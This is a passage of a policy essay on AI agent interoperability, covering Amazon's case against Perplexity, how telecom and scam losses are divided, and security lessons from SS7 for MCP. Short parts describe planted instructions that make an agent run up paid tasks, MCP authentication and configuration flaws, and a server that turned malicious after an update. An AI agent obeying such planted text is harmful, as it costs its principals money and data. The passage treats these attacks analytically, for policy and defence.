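Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon can still set conditions for its own users. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Amazon has lost only the use of hacking laws to keep out agents that run on a shopper's own machine. Amazon has since turned to contract law. Its amended complaint, filed on 21 September, also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to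 remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse cannot see people's passwords.

The ruling may matter less for handoffs between agents than for shopping by agents. When A passes a task to B, A's server contacts B's server directly, so A is probably the one gaining access. In 2016 the same court held Power Ventures liable for sending messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. So B could probably still use the hacking law against a company that ignored a clear refusal. Smith limited the decision to the facts of the case and left open whether a company with more control over its agent would be liable.

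### Should companies have to accept other companies' agents?

The Ninth Circuit's decision does not oblige Amazon to let agents in. A law could, and the best argument for one is the argument behind the 1996 Act. A company with a large market share can use security as an excuse to keep out rivals. Amazon launched its own agents in 2025. One of them, Buy for Me, shops on other retailers' websites, and some small retailers complained in early 2026 that Amazon had included their products without asking. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. If each large company admits only its own agents, customers of a small agent company will be in much the same position as telephone customers who can't call people on other networks.

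The security excuse can also be weaker than it sounds. Smith found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's. The court thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice.

The main argument against a general duty is that it would force C to accept tasks from companies it distrusts and then answer for the results. Telephone carriers had such a duty, but in return they were not liable for what callers said, and agent companies lack that protection. Giving C a carrier's immunity would solve that problem but remove much of C's reason to check anything. The duty to complete calls also delayed call blocking for years. Email and internet peering grew enormously without any duty to accept traffic.

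A duty limited to the largest companies would avoid most of these problems. The 1996 Act puts its heaviest obligations on established local carriers. Similarly, the EU's Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to connect with smaller messaging services that ask, as long as they preserve its level of security. For agents, the duty could apply to companies that control access to a large part of a market. They would publish their conditions for admitting outside agents, apply the same conditions to their own, and give reasons for each refusal. They could block a dangerous agent immediately, but would have to justify the block to an independent body within days, because the nine months that Section 252 allows would be far too long.

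In return, outside agents would have to identify themselves. They now have a good reason not to, because a site that can recognise an agent can also block it. Bulk email senders accepted authentication because it helped get their messages delivered, and agents need a similar reward. Under such a rule, Amazon could turn Muse away for hiding its identity or mishandling passwords, if Muse does either, but not for skipping the personalised recommendations on Amazon's shopping pages, which Amazon also complains about.

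## Deciding who bears the loss

Disconnecting C would not return the man's $400. Someone has to bear that loss, and who bears it affects how hard each company works to prevent the next one. Telephone carriers have long gotten this wrong, because their payment system can reward a carrier for delivering fraudulent calls.

### How a hijacked switchboard makes money

In some countries, terminating providers charge far more per minute to deliver an international call than it costs them. *Number misuse* (2023), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, explains that some carriers made large profits this way by using their monopoly over calls to a country code. Where the state ran the carrier, foreign callers in effect subsidised the country's taxpayers. With premium-rate numbers, whoever rents the number also gets a share of the charge, which is how telephone advice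 lines earn money.

In international revenue share fraud, a fraudster rents phone numbers that are expensive to call and makes other people's phones call them. Suppose a foreign provider pays the fraudster $0.15 for each minute of calls to the rented numbers. On Friday evening, the fraudster guesses the password of an office switchboard and has it call those numbers, seven calls at a time, for 48 hours. That produces about 20,000 minutes of calls at $0.50 a minute, or $10,000. The office's telephone company owes this sum to an intermediate carrier, which keeps $1,000 and passes $9,000 to the foreign provider. The foreign provider keeps $6,000 and pays the fraudster $3,000. On Monday morning the office discovers the calls, and either the office or its telephone company has to cover the $10,000. The intermediate carrier and the foreign provider, which together keep $7,000, may have known nothing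 about the fraud.

The outcome changes if carriers withhold payment. This table shows each party's gain or loss, ignoring the carriers' running costs.

| Party | Everyone pays | Only the originating provider withholds | All carriers withhold, after the fraudster has collected | All carriers withhold, before the fraudster collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | −$10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Originating provider | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
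| Intermediate provider | +$1,000 | −$9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Terminating provider | +$6,000 | +$6,000 | −$3,000 | 0 |
| Fraudster | +$3,000 | +$3,000 | +$3,000 | 0 |

If everyone pays, the intermediate and terminating providers earn more from more fraud. If the intermediate provider cannot collect but still has to pay for delivery, it has a strong reason to watch for sudden bursts of calls to expensive numbers. If it can withhold payment too, the terminating provider loses whatever it has already paid the fraudster. The terminating provider will then want to delay such payouts for a few weeks and find out who is renting its numbers.

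This works only if disputes move faster than payouts, which they often don't. *International Revenue Share Fraud*, a guide from the carrier software vendor ConnexCS, describes how each company disputes the charge with the next one along the path. By the time the dispute reaches the end, the fraudster has often collected the money and moved to new numbers.

International carriers have tried to fix this with a voluntary code. Signatories promise to stop payments to fraudsters and share information about suspicious traffic, according to TelecomDrive's *Global Wholesale Telecoms Carriers Collaborate to Combat Fraud in International Telecoms*. Commsrisk's *i3Forum and ITW GLF Tackle IRSF Fraud with Opt-Out* reports that 26 carriers agreed to let other companies opt out of sending calls to revenue share numbers. The February 2024 text of the *Code of Conduct against fraud* requires a carrier that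 connects directly to such numbers to mark them in its price list, but it does not hold an intermediate carrier accountable if that carrier did not know about them, which gives intermediate carriers little reason to ask.

The code has not solved the problem. The Global Leaders' Forum, the carrier group behind the code, surveyed carriers for its *2025 GLF Fraud Report* (2025), and 67% reported a high volume of revenue share fraud, up from 48% a year earlier. Only 28 carriers answered that question, so the rise amounts to about five companies. The report attributes the problem partly to carriers that still do not stop the payments, and fewer than half of those surveyed successfully resolved more than 40% of their disputes.

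Estimates of the total loss are rough. The usual source is a survey by the CFCA, an industry anti-fraud association. TNS's *The Telecom Fraud Landscape in 2026* quotes its estimate of $41.82 billion for 2025, up from $38.95 billion in 2023. These figures cover many kinds of telecom fraud, including scam texts and false caller numbers. Estimates of consumer losses to scams vary even more. Commsrisk's *Global Scam Losses Fell 57%* points out that a leading anti-scam group put worldwide losses at $1.03 trillion in its 2024 report and $442 billion in its 2025 report. Crime probably did not fall by more than half in a year, so such figures are a poor basis for setting a levy or an insurance premium.

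### Traffic pumping in the United States

A payment system can cause the same trouble without any crime. For example, rural carriers hosted free conference lines to attract huge amounts of traffic, and shared their high delivery fees with the companies that ran the lines. Critics called this traffic pumping. Callers liked the service and had no reason to complain. Long-distance companies paid the fees and spread the cost over all their customers, most of whom had never used the lines. By 2007, some long-distance companies were blocking the lines.

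In 2011 the FCC ordered carriers with such revenue-sharing deals to cut their fees if they received at least three times as many minutes as they sent, or if their traffic had more than doubled in a year. As the FCC phased out most delivery charges, the pumping shifted to the charges it had not yet cut, mainly those for carrying calls to the rural exchange. In 2019 the FCC made the carriers that pumped traffic pay those charges themselves. It had to act again in 2023 because some of these carriers had routed calls through internet-based companies to avoid the traffic test.

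The FCC removed the profit by changing who paid. This was much simpler than an investigation because the FCC did not have to prove that anyone had acted dishonestly. But it needed three attempts, since any remaining per-minute charge attracted the same behaviour.

### Singapore's fixed order of payers

Carriers mostly argue about losses with each other, but when a scammer empties someone's bank account, that person bears the loss first. Singapore, Australia and the European Union have each designed rules to shift some of that loss to companies.

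Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024, according to Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*. It covers phishing, in which a scammer poses as a legitimate organisation, obtains a customer's login details and takes money without permission. Banks have to send payment alerts, let customers report fraud at any hour, and hold payments that rapidly drain a large balance. Phone companies have to filter text messages for scams.

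IMDA, the telecom regulator, calls the order of payers a waterfall. The bank comes first because it holds the money and can stop it from leaving. If the bank broke any of its duties, it compensates the victim in full, as a minister confirmed in an answer reproduced in the Leader of the Opposition's *Ensuring Government’s Shared Responsibility Framework for Equitable Sharing of Losses* (2023). If the bank met its duties but the phone company did not, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer gets nothing under the framework.

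This order replaces a long argument about blame with a short list of factual questions, such as whether the bank sent an alert. Oddly, if both companies failed, the bank pays everything, so the phone company benefits from the bank's mistake.

The larger weakness is how few scams the framework covers. It does not apply when victims make or authorise the transfer themselves, which they did in 79% of scam cases as of the first half of 2025, according to MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). The figure for the whole year was 81.8%, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*.

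Scams have nevertheless fallen since it began. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports 16,821 cases in the first half of 2026, 14.4% fewer than a year earlier and 37% fewer than in the first half of 2024. Phishing fell significantly, but so did scams in which callers pose as friends and victims generally send the money themselves. Other measures therefore probably explain much of the decline.

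Disputes over losses rose in the meantime. Singapore's mediation centre for financial complaints received 1,515 fraud and scam claims in the year to June 2026, up 18% (Chor, 2026, *Fraud, scam claims against S’pore financial firms rise for third year*). These include claims outside the framework. One came from a 74-year-old woman who had transferred about S$1.2 million to people posing as officials. She accepted her bank's offer of 10% as a goodwill payment. In June a tribunal made another victim bear a S$3,800 loss because he had ignored his bank's repeated warnings, according to CNA's *Man lost S$3,800 in card phishing scam after clicking on TikTok ad* (2026).

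### Australia's equal split

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers banks, phone companies and large digital platforms. Most of its duties start on 31 March 2027, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*, so it has no results yet.

*Internal Dispute Resolution under the Scams Prevention Framework* (Australian Treasury, 2026) explains how companies should divide scam losses. Companies that broke their duties would pay equal shares. If a scam cost someone A$9,000 and a bank, a phone company and a platform had all broken their duties, each would pay A$3,000. The companies could agree to a different split only in exceptional cases. A company could not reduce its share by blaming a business outside the framework, because the customer would then bear the difference. For verified losses below A$3,000, companies would refund the victim automatically, since an investigation could cost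 more than the loss.

Consumer groups and the industries that would pay for the automatic refund both criticised it, according to Information Age's *Scam victims could get automatic payouts*. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) warns that the refund could become a "honeypot" for small, frequent scams because the proposal has no exception for grossly negligent customers. The firm notes that scammers already seem to be moving towards smaller amounts. Australians lost A$2.18 billion in 2025, more than the year before, while the median loss fell from A$500 to A$400. The objection is serious because a guaranteed refund also makes it profitable to invent a scam and claim for it.

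The equal split may still change. In September, the draft rules did not yet cover how to divide liability, according to Mallesons' *AFCA consults on proposed Scam Rules ahead of SPF launch* (2026). The ombudsman could add companies to a complaint at any stage, according to the same law firm's summary, so a victim would not have to know in advance which companies the scam had passed through.

### Refunds before arguments in the European Union

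EU law separates the refund from the question of who finally bears the loss. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026) describes a Polish case in which a woman selling something online followed a false link and typed her bank login into a copy of her bank's website. A thief took about €700, and the bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. On 15 October the court held that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. After paying the refund, the bank can claim the money back from the customer if it proves gross negligence.

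That decision does not help people who make the payment themselves. A new Payment Services Regulation would help some of them by making banks refund customers tricked by a fraudster posing as the bank. Member states adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December. Banks would have 15 business days to pay, subject to conditions (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Under the political agreement behind the regulation, a bank could then recover the money from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and did not remove it.

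### Payments that could reward abuse by agents

Per-task fees are the closest equivalent to delivery charges. Suppose an attacker plants text that makes a firm's agent send 50,000 small tasks, at $0.20 each, to a service the attacker runs. The firm owes $10,000, as the office with the hijacked switchboard did, and any marketplace that takes a commission earns money from the fraud. The switchboard fraud took a weekend, but agents could run up this bill in minutes.

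Usage charges can reward abuse even if nobody breaks into a system. Commsrisk describes how criminals use bots to request one-time passwords from websites. The website pays for each text message, and the criminals collect part of the revenue from the numbers that receive the messages. Elon Musk complained that this was costing Twitter $60 million a year. A company that offers an agent for free could have the same problem if the agent calls a paid tool for each request. Someone who gets a share of the tool's revenue could flood the agent with requests.

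Referral fees affect which company gets the work. In the debt case, suppose C collects $400, gives $300 to A's customer and keeps $100, from which it pays B $20 for the referral. B has a reason to choose the collector that pays the highest fee, and both B and C earn more if C frightens people into paying.

Companies could remove much of this reward by delaying payment for risky tasks by perhaps two weeks. If someone reports abuse, the money stays on hold until a trace shows what happened. A neutral payment company should hold it, because otherwise A could invent a complaint to avoid paying an honest partner. Customers could also set an hourly spending limit, which would have stopped the 50,000 tasks early. And every company should return what it earned from an abusive task, whether or not it was at fault. In the debt case, that would give the man $100.

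### Choosing a rule for the debt case

Suppose B and C have returned their fees, and A's customer has disappeared with the remaining $300. The four main ways of dividing this loss give different results, especially when nobody was at fault or C cannot pay.

| Rule | Who pays the $300 | If nobody did wrong | If C cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | Each company pays according to its share of the blame | The victim bears the loss | The man loses C's share, unless the law makes A and B cover it |
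| Fixed order: C, then B, then A | C pays it all if C broke a duty | The victim bears the loss, unless the first company must pay regardless | The man gets nothing, unless the claim moves to B |
| Equal split | $100 each, if all three broke a duty | The victim bears the loss, unless companies that met their duties also contribute | The man gets $200 |
| Insurance or a shared fund | The insurer or fund pays, and can claim from a company at fault | It pays if its terms cover such losses | It pays |

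A fixed order combined with the EU's practice of refunding first suits small losses best. C should pay the man within days because it took the final action and he can at least see who contacted him. C could then recover money from A and B, using the records of what each company received and passed on. If those records don't settle the shares, an equal split would be good enough, since working out exact shares of $300 could easily cost more than $300.

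The order should depend on who suffered the loss. If an agent buys the wrong product for A's own customer, A should pay first, because the customer has a contract with A and may never have heard of B or C. Singapore's last step, where the customer bears the loss, is harder to justify when the victim is an outsider. A bank customer can at least take care with a password, but the man in the debt case did not choose to use any of these agents.

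For large losses, fault matters more. If agents from three companies together caused $3 million of damage, an equal split would cost a company that made one small mistake $1 million, and honest small companies might stop accepting work. A court or arbitrator should divide such losses by fault, since the amount at stake justifies the expense of a proceeding. Rules could let the victim collect the full sum from any company at fault, as some liability laws already do, so that the companies, rather than the victim, wait for the loss to be divided.

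Quick refunds need protection against false claims. Someone could run both the supposed debt collector and a thousand invented victims, and claim $300,000 in refunds. Each claim should therefore have to match a real task in the companies' records and a payment that left the victim's account. As in EU law, a company could delay a refund if it reported specific grounds for suspecting the claimant.

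### Losses without a wrongdoer

Assigning losses by fault, by a fixed order based on duties, or by an equal split among companies in breach would leave the victim of forty lawful collectors uncompensated. A shared fund, financed by a small charge on each risky task, could cover the loss. If one risky task in 100,000 caused such a loss, averaging $400, the charge would be 0.4 cents per task before administrative costs. Nobody knows the rate yet, so a fund should start with a limit on each claim and adjust the charge as evidence comes in.

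A fund is a poor remedy for losses that are tiny for each person but large in total. If pricing agents settle on prices 5% above the competitive level, it makes little sense to collect a levy from companies, because they will pass it on to the same shoppers. Competition authorities need to address the high prices directly.

Sometimes it would be better to change the payments, as the FCC did with traffic pumping. The tenth collector to contact someone in a day could pay a much higher fee than the first, with the extra money going to the fund. This would discourage many collectors from contacting the same person in one day, without anyone having to prove wrongdoing. But the companies would need a shared count of contacts, which would contain sensitive information about who is in debt.

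### When a company cannot pay

A fixed order works badly if the first company in it cannot pay. Under Singapore's order, a bank's breach ends the inquiry, which is reasonable because banks can almost always pay a phishing claim. Agent companies may be much weaker financially. If C cannot pay, the claim should move to B, which chose C and could have checked its finances. This would also discourage B from handing risky work to companies that exist only to absorb the blame. Australia's refusal to consider the role of unregulated businesses would have a similar effect if C had never registered. But if C is registered and bankrupt, an equal split leaves C's share unpaid unless A and B have to cover it.

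Another option is a deposit. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes that agents' operators put up money that they forfeit for violations, and that the system suspend small payments to them as a further sanction. Ruan works for a foundation whose own digital token would provide these deposits, but a bank guarantee would serve the same purpose. Deposits are most useful against companies that plan to disappear, though a high deposit would also keep out honest newcomers.

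Compulsory insurance would cost newcomers less at the start. An insurer could also charge more to companies with poor records, so a careless company would pay more even before anyone sued it. But a policy can have gaps. Chor describes a woman in Singapore who had insurance against scams and lost S$5,000 on a phishing website. Her policy covered scams by phone, email or WhatsApp, but not phishing websites, so she got nothing. Rules for agents should therefore specify what a policy has to cover, including harm to strangers and tasks that the insured company's agent passed on.

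Insurers may not want to sell such policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Insurers' main difficulty is that thousands of agent companies may rent the same model, so one fault in it could produce claims against all of them at once, whereas a car insurer can rely on its customers not all crashing on the same day. Private insurance could handle ordinary mistakes up to a fixed limit per incident. A shared fund for losses above that limit would need large reserves or a government guarantee.

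## Who writes the technical standards, and why security is hard to add later

A flaw in a shared protocol can hurt thousands of companies at once, just as a flaw in a shared model can. Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), the set of protocols telephone networks use to exchange instructions, has had such a flaw since the 1980s, and regulators were still trying to contain it in 2026.

### A system that trusted every member

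When a British customer lands in Spain and turns on a phone, the Spanish network checks with the British one that the customer is genuine, and the British network needs to know where to send the customer's calls and texts. The two networks exchange this information in short control messages, called signalling. 2G and 3G networks send these messages over SS7, according to *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security* (2025), a decision by Ofcom, the UK telecom regulator. Each message carries the sending network's address, called a global title, which has the form of a mobile number but doesn't belong to any customer.

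Engineers designed SS7 for telephone companies they assumed were trustworthy. *Bad Connection*, published in April 2026 by Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, explains that, as a result, a network cannot verify who sent a message or whether anyone altered it on the way, and the contents are not encrypted. A network that receives a request for a customer's location may return it, because roaming depends on such responses.

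The membership then grew to include more than a thousand mobile operators, which now connect to each other and to companies that send bulk texts, look up numbers or run mobile brands on someone else's network. Some operators also lease out their network addresses, called global titles. The lessee's messages then appear to come from the operator, which never sees them if the lessee sends them by another route. The lessee may also sublease the address.

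Ofcom found that British addresses had become one of the most significant and persistent sources of malicious signalling in the world, partly because other networks presumed they were safe. People with access to them have tracked phones and intercepted the text messages that banks and other services use to confirm a login. IT Brew's *CISA official warns US telecom networks are vulnerable to spying* (2024) reports that an official said there was reliable information about American carriers also leasing addresses to entities abroad. Customers with 4G and 5G phones are exposed too, because these phones often also register with the older network in case they lose coverage.

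### What has and has not improved

Operators have installed firewalls that block message types no foreign network should send. These help, but some harmful messages are of the same type as legitimate ones, and attackers spread their requests over several networks to avoid notice.

Diameter, the 4G replacement for SS7, was supposed to solve the problem by supporting encryption and letting networks authenticate each other. Citizen Lab found that operators have largely failed to use these protections and still trust neighbouring networks instead. *When Core-Network Elements Become Reachable* (2026) cites research that found some operators' core equipment reachable from public networks without encryption.

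Attackers have adapted to the change of protocol. In one campaign that Citizen Lab followed, tracking attempts over SS7 fell from 9,939 in 2023 to 91 in 2025, while attempts over Diameter rose from 697 to 2,622. The total fell sharply, but the counts include only attempts that cooperating firewalls recorded, so they do not show that tracking is declining overall. Publicity has not deterred attackers much. Citizen Lab identified one Swedish address as a frequent source of tracking in 2023, and it sent more than 1,700 further attacks by April 2025.

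The mobile industry first tried a voluntary code against abusive leasing. In March 2023 the GSMA advised its members not to lease global titles. It asked members that kept leasing to vet their lessees, route the lessees' traffic through their own networks and accept responsibility for it. Commsrisk reported that two years later the code had no meaningful signatories. Ofcom concluded that the code had not worked and banned leasing. New leases became illegal in April 2025 and existing ones a year later, except for two difficult types of migration, which had until 22 October 2026. It is too early to measure the effect. Commsrisk also complained that other countries had not followed, so an attacker who loses a British global title can look for one elsewhere.

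Switching off the old networks will take even longer. British operators have promised to end 2G and 3G service by 2033, but they will have to keep SS7 connections after that for customers who travel to countries that still use SS7.

*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a report, commissioned in 2022 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's telephone networks. CISA withheld the report for four years, until the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained it through a lawsuit and released it in November 2026. In the meantime, a suspected Chinese group called Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine large American carriers. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose mandatory security standards and prevent the breaches. This is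 uncertain, because former officials told Gallagher that the group used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to break in, so standards that dealt only with SS7 would not have kept it out.

The FCC opened an inquiry into both protocols in 2024, according to CyberScoop. In November 2025, senators Wyden and Warner asked two other agencies to encourage the FCC to keep minimum security standards mandatory, but the FCC voted that month to withdraw the ruling they were based on.

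Authentication would not stop every attack, since an intruder may be inside a genuine network. *SilentAir Hackers Intercept Calls, SMS From Inside Mobile Networks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a group that hijacked equipment inside mobile networks to intercept calls and texts, mainly those of Taiwanese subscribers. An attacker who controls B's agent would likewise pass authentication.

Leasing is the part of this history that agent companies could most easily repeat. Suppose B is registered and, for a monthly fee, lets an unregistered firm send tasks with B's signing key. To C, the tasks would appear to come from B. A register of agent companies needs a rule on borrowed keys from the start. It could forbid lending them, or treat every task signed with B's key as B's own, which would make B much more careful about who borrows it.

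### Secure protocols that few people used

The internet had a similar problem, even though engineers had already written the solutions. Bucknall and colleagues compare several protocols that took many years to spread, and the table gives their adoption figures.

| Protocol | What it does | Year of the standard | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encrypts traffic between a website and its visitors | 2000 | In 2017, half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default |
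| DNSSEC | Signs entries in the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses | 2005 | Under 10% |
| RPKI | Lets networks check who may announce a route to a block of addresses | 2012 | Reached 50% only recently |
| IPv6 | Provides far more internet addresses | 1998 | About 50% of users |

IPv6 is a weaker example than the others, because its main purpose is to provide addresses, not security. But it shows how slowly a network replaces something that still works.

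One obstacle to HTTPS was the certificate each website needed, which was expensive and hard to install, even for experts. For years, websites used encryption mostly for payments, where the card industry required it.

The other obstacle was that early adopters gained little. Suppose a bank signs its directory entry with DNSSEC. The signature protects a customer only if the customer's internet provider checks it. If 10% of lookups go through providers that check, the bank protects 10% of its visitors. Waiting until 90% do would give it nine times as much protection for the same expense. Providers also have reason to wait, since checking brings little benefit while few websites sign. Everyone can therefore be rational to wait, even if they would all be better off adopting the protocol together.

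Bucknall and colleagues identify three changes that finally made HTTPS common:

- **Free tools.** A service called Let's Encrypt began to issue certificates free of charge and automated much of the work.
- **Changed defaults.** Web browsers began to warn people about unencrypted websites.
- **Mandates.** The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

These changes came at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed, but they probably worked better together. A browser warning would have been unfair to a small charity when certificates were expensive, and free certificates might have attracted little interest if visitors never noticed when a site lacked one. Email authentication also spread quickly once Gmail required it of bulk senders. The mandate for signed telephone calls came without a cheap way to replace old exchanges, which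 may be why smaller American carriers still sign so little of their traffic.

For agents, Bucknall and colleagues suggest free, automatic security checks for MCP servers, software kits that warn users about unverified servers, and purchasing rules under which governments and large companies require verification for critical servers. Changing the software kits looks the most promising. Most developers build on a few official kits, so a new default could reach them through a routine update, while a purchasing rule affects only companies that want to sell to whoever sets it. But verifying servers requires an agreed test, and MCP does not yet define many of the security features that such a test would check.

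### What researchers have found in MCP

MCP began as a way to connect a program to tools on the same computer, and its first version did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used security search engines to find 28,715 possible MCP servers on the open internet, then sent each a standard greeting and confirmed that 7,973 were live. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without logging in.

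That figure probably overstates the danger, since most of the open servers Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. But one belonged to a company that had meant to keep it internal, and anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

The best-known result concerns servers that do ask for a login. Before a user can give an agent's software access to an account, the software has to register with the server. So many different programs use MCP that registering each by hand would be impractical, and in March 2025 the protocol recommended a way for programs to register themselves when they connect. If a server implements this carelessly, an attacker may be able to intercept the user's permission and take over the account. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found flaws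 of this kind in 115 of them (96.6%). Every server had at least one security flaw, and there were 325 in total.

These 119 servers are only about 1.5% of the live ones. All of them allowed programs to register themselves, so the 96.6% figure does not apply to servers that use other methods. The researchers could not test another 316 servers because of strict company access controls, and those may well be more secure. The result is still worrying, because these are working services that link to people's accounts, and in some cases an attacker could have used the flaws to steal data. But the study did not test ordinary websites in the same way, so it cannot show how much worse MCP servers are.

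In November 2025, MCP's maintainers changed the preferred registration method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing programs would still work. Insecure features tend to survive this way, because a server that accepts both methods may keep the weaknesses of the older one.

A dispute in April 2026 was even closer to the history of SS7. OX Security, a security company, pointed out that MCP's official software kits run a start-up command from a settings file without checking it, so someone who can change the file may be able to run any program. Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol assumes that the settings are trustworthy and leaves it to application developers to protect them. That position is defensible, since a person who can edit files on someone's computer can usually do other damage. One proposed fix was to start only verified servers,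 but this would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its developer published a description in the required format. Such a change becomes more disruptive as developers build more servers.

Checking a server once would not be enough either. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for sending email that behaved properly for 15 versions and then began secretly copying messages to an outsider. The official registry of servers has put off code scanning until a later version.

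Despite these examples, Bucknall and colleagues say they have not shown a security deficit in MCP. They argue that the conditions for one exist, and they ask for more measurements. They also point out that internet users do not become much better at recognising scams from one year to the next, whereas developers update language models every few months. An update might make a model resistant to planted instructions that worked on the previous version, or vulnerable to ones that did not.

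### The danger of fixing a standard too early

If security becomes harder to add with every new user, settling it early makes sense, but an early standard can also preserve a mistake. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) warns about both problems. Manufacturers sold internet-connected cameras with fixed passwords and no practical way to update them, and attackers used such devices to build the Mirai botnet. The paper also cautions against locking in designs before anyone understands their long-term consequences. This matters most for agents in robots, vehicles and medical devices, where the AI model may change within weeks while the machine stays in use for decades.

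Their example of a better path is QUIC, a protocol that Google developed to carry web traffic faster. Google used it successfully, but turning it into an open internet standard took years of work and a significant redesign. This meant that one company tested QUIC in practice and others also reviewed it.

The safest things to standardise early for agents are probably the few that every design will need, such as who signed a task, which chain it belongs to and which action the sender wants. Methods for detecting harmful instructions will likely change too quickly to standardise early. Each version of a protocol should also state when companies must stop accepting the previous one. MCP has changed its authentication rules several times since 2024, so protocols can change quickly, but a fallback with no end date could still be in use in ten years.

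### Four bodies that set the rules

The organisations that write or administer these standards differ mainly in who makes the final decision.

| Body | Who decides | Its role | How an outsider can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Member governments | Published the international SS7 standards; has started on standards for AI agents | Persuade a government |
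| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Participants, by rough consensus, with final approval by a steering group | Maintains most internet protocols, including those for signing calls | Join a working group, which requires no membership |
| Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority | The telephone industry | Sets the policy on which US carriers may sign calls | Complain to the authority or the FCC |
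| Agentic AI Foundation | Mainly eight companies | Holds MCP and, since August 2026, A2A | Contribute to a project, or pay to join at a lower level |

The ITU, a United Nations agency, has the clearest claim to represent the public, because governments control it. But it can be slow. In the 1980s, it worked with the International Organization for Standardization on a set of network protocols called OSI. The European Community, national telephone administrations and large computer companies supported OSI. National delegations spent years negotiating complete specifications before anyone had built working versions, and their compromises made OSI very complicated. Universities were already using TCP/IP, the protocols of today's internet. By the early 1990s, some OSI committees were organising their work by email over TCP/IP.

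The IETF took the opposite approach and expected working software along with each proposal. Anyone can participate, and groups often hum to gauge agreement. A committee of ten randomly selected participants appoints the leaders. Twenty eligible participants can petition to remove a leader, which then requires a three-quarters majority of a recall committee. In practice, participation is less equal. Companies pay employees to take part full-time, and the most influential tenth of authors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft standards from 2010 to 2019. Critics also say a confrontational style drives away non-profit organisations.

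The authority that runs US call signing has a narrower job, applying standards that others wrote. Its record on false attestations shows that industry control can be a problem even when the technical standard is sound, because the companies that would have to pay for enforcement also run the authority.

Control of the Agentic AI Foundation is much more concentrated than control of the IETF. Its eight "platinum" members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its charter allows no more than eight. Each has a seat on the governing board and on the technical committee. The next level of members shares one board seat, and the lower levels have none. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter for the first three years. The foundation for PyTorch, a widely used AI software project also hosted by the Linux Foundation,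 gives its lower-level members more seats.

Two lead maintainers, not the foundation, have the final say over what goes into MCP, with six core maintainers under them. The lead maintainers serve for life, and only they may propose changes to how the project is governed. All of MCP's leaders work for the eight platinum companies. Bucknall and colleagues note that the leaders could favour their employers' products or refuse a security measure that their employers disliked, but do not accuse anyone of abusing this power. Dissatisfied developers could copy the protocol and start a rival version, but it would probably fail because most of the companies that could support it already support MCP.

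The US government has so far chosen to work with industry. NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage trusted use of agents and keep the United States ahead in the technology. By autumn it had supported the concept paper on agent identity and a request for comments on agent security. NIST cannot compel companies to follow its advice, but other agencies can make its standards a condition of government contracts, which would give the initiative some of the force that the federal HTTPS rule had.

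Setting up another standards body would add to an already confusing number of standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 standards related to AI and finds that companies are unsure which ones to follow. A small AI agent company is more likely to ignore the collection than to read it.

### Speed, representation and compulsion

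Small groups can move quickly. MCP's maintainers replaced their preferred registration method about eight months after introducing it, while telephone companies have known about the weaknesses of SS7 for well over a decade. Wide representation does not guarantee security, since SS7 became an international standard through the ITU. Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated control might be good, or even necessary, for MCP's security.

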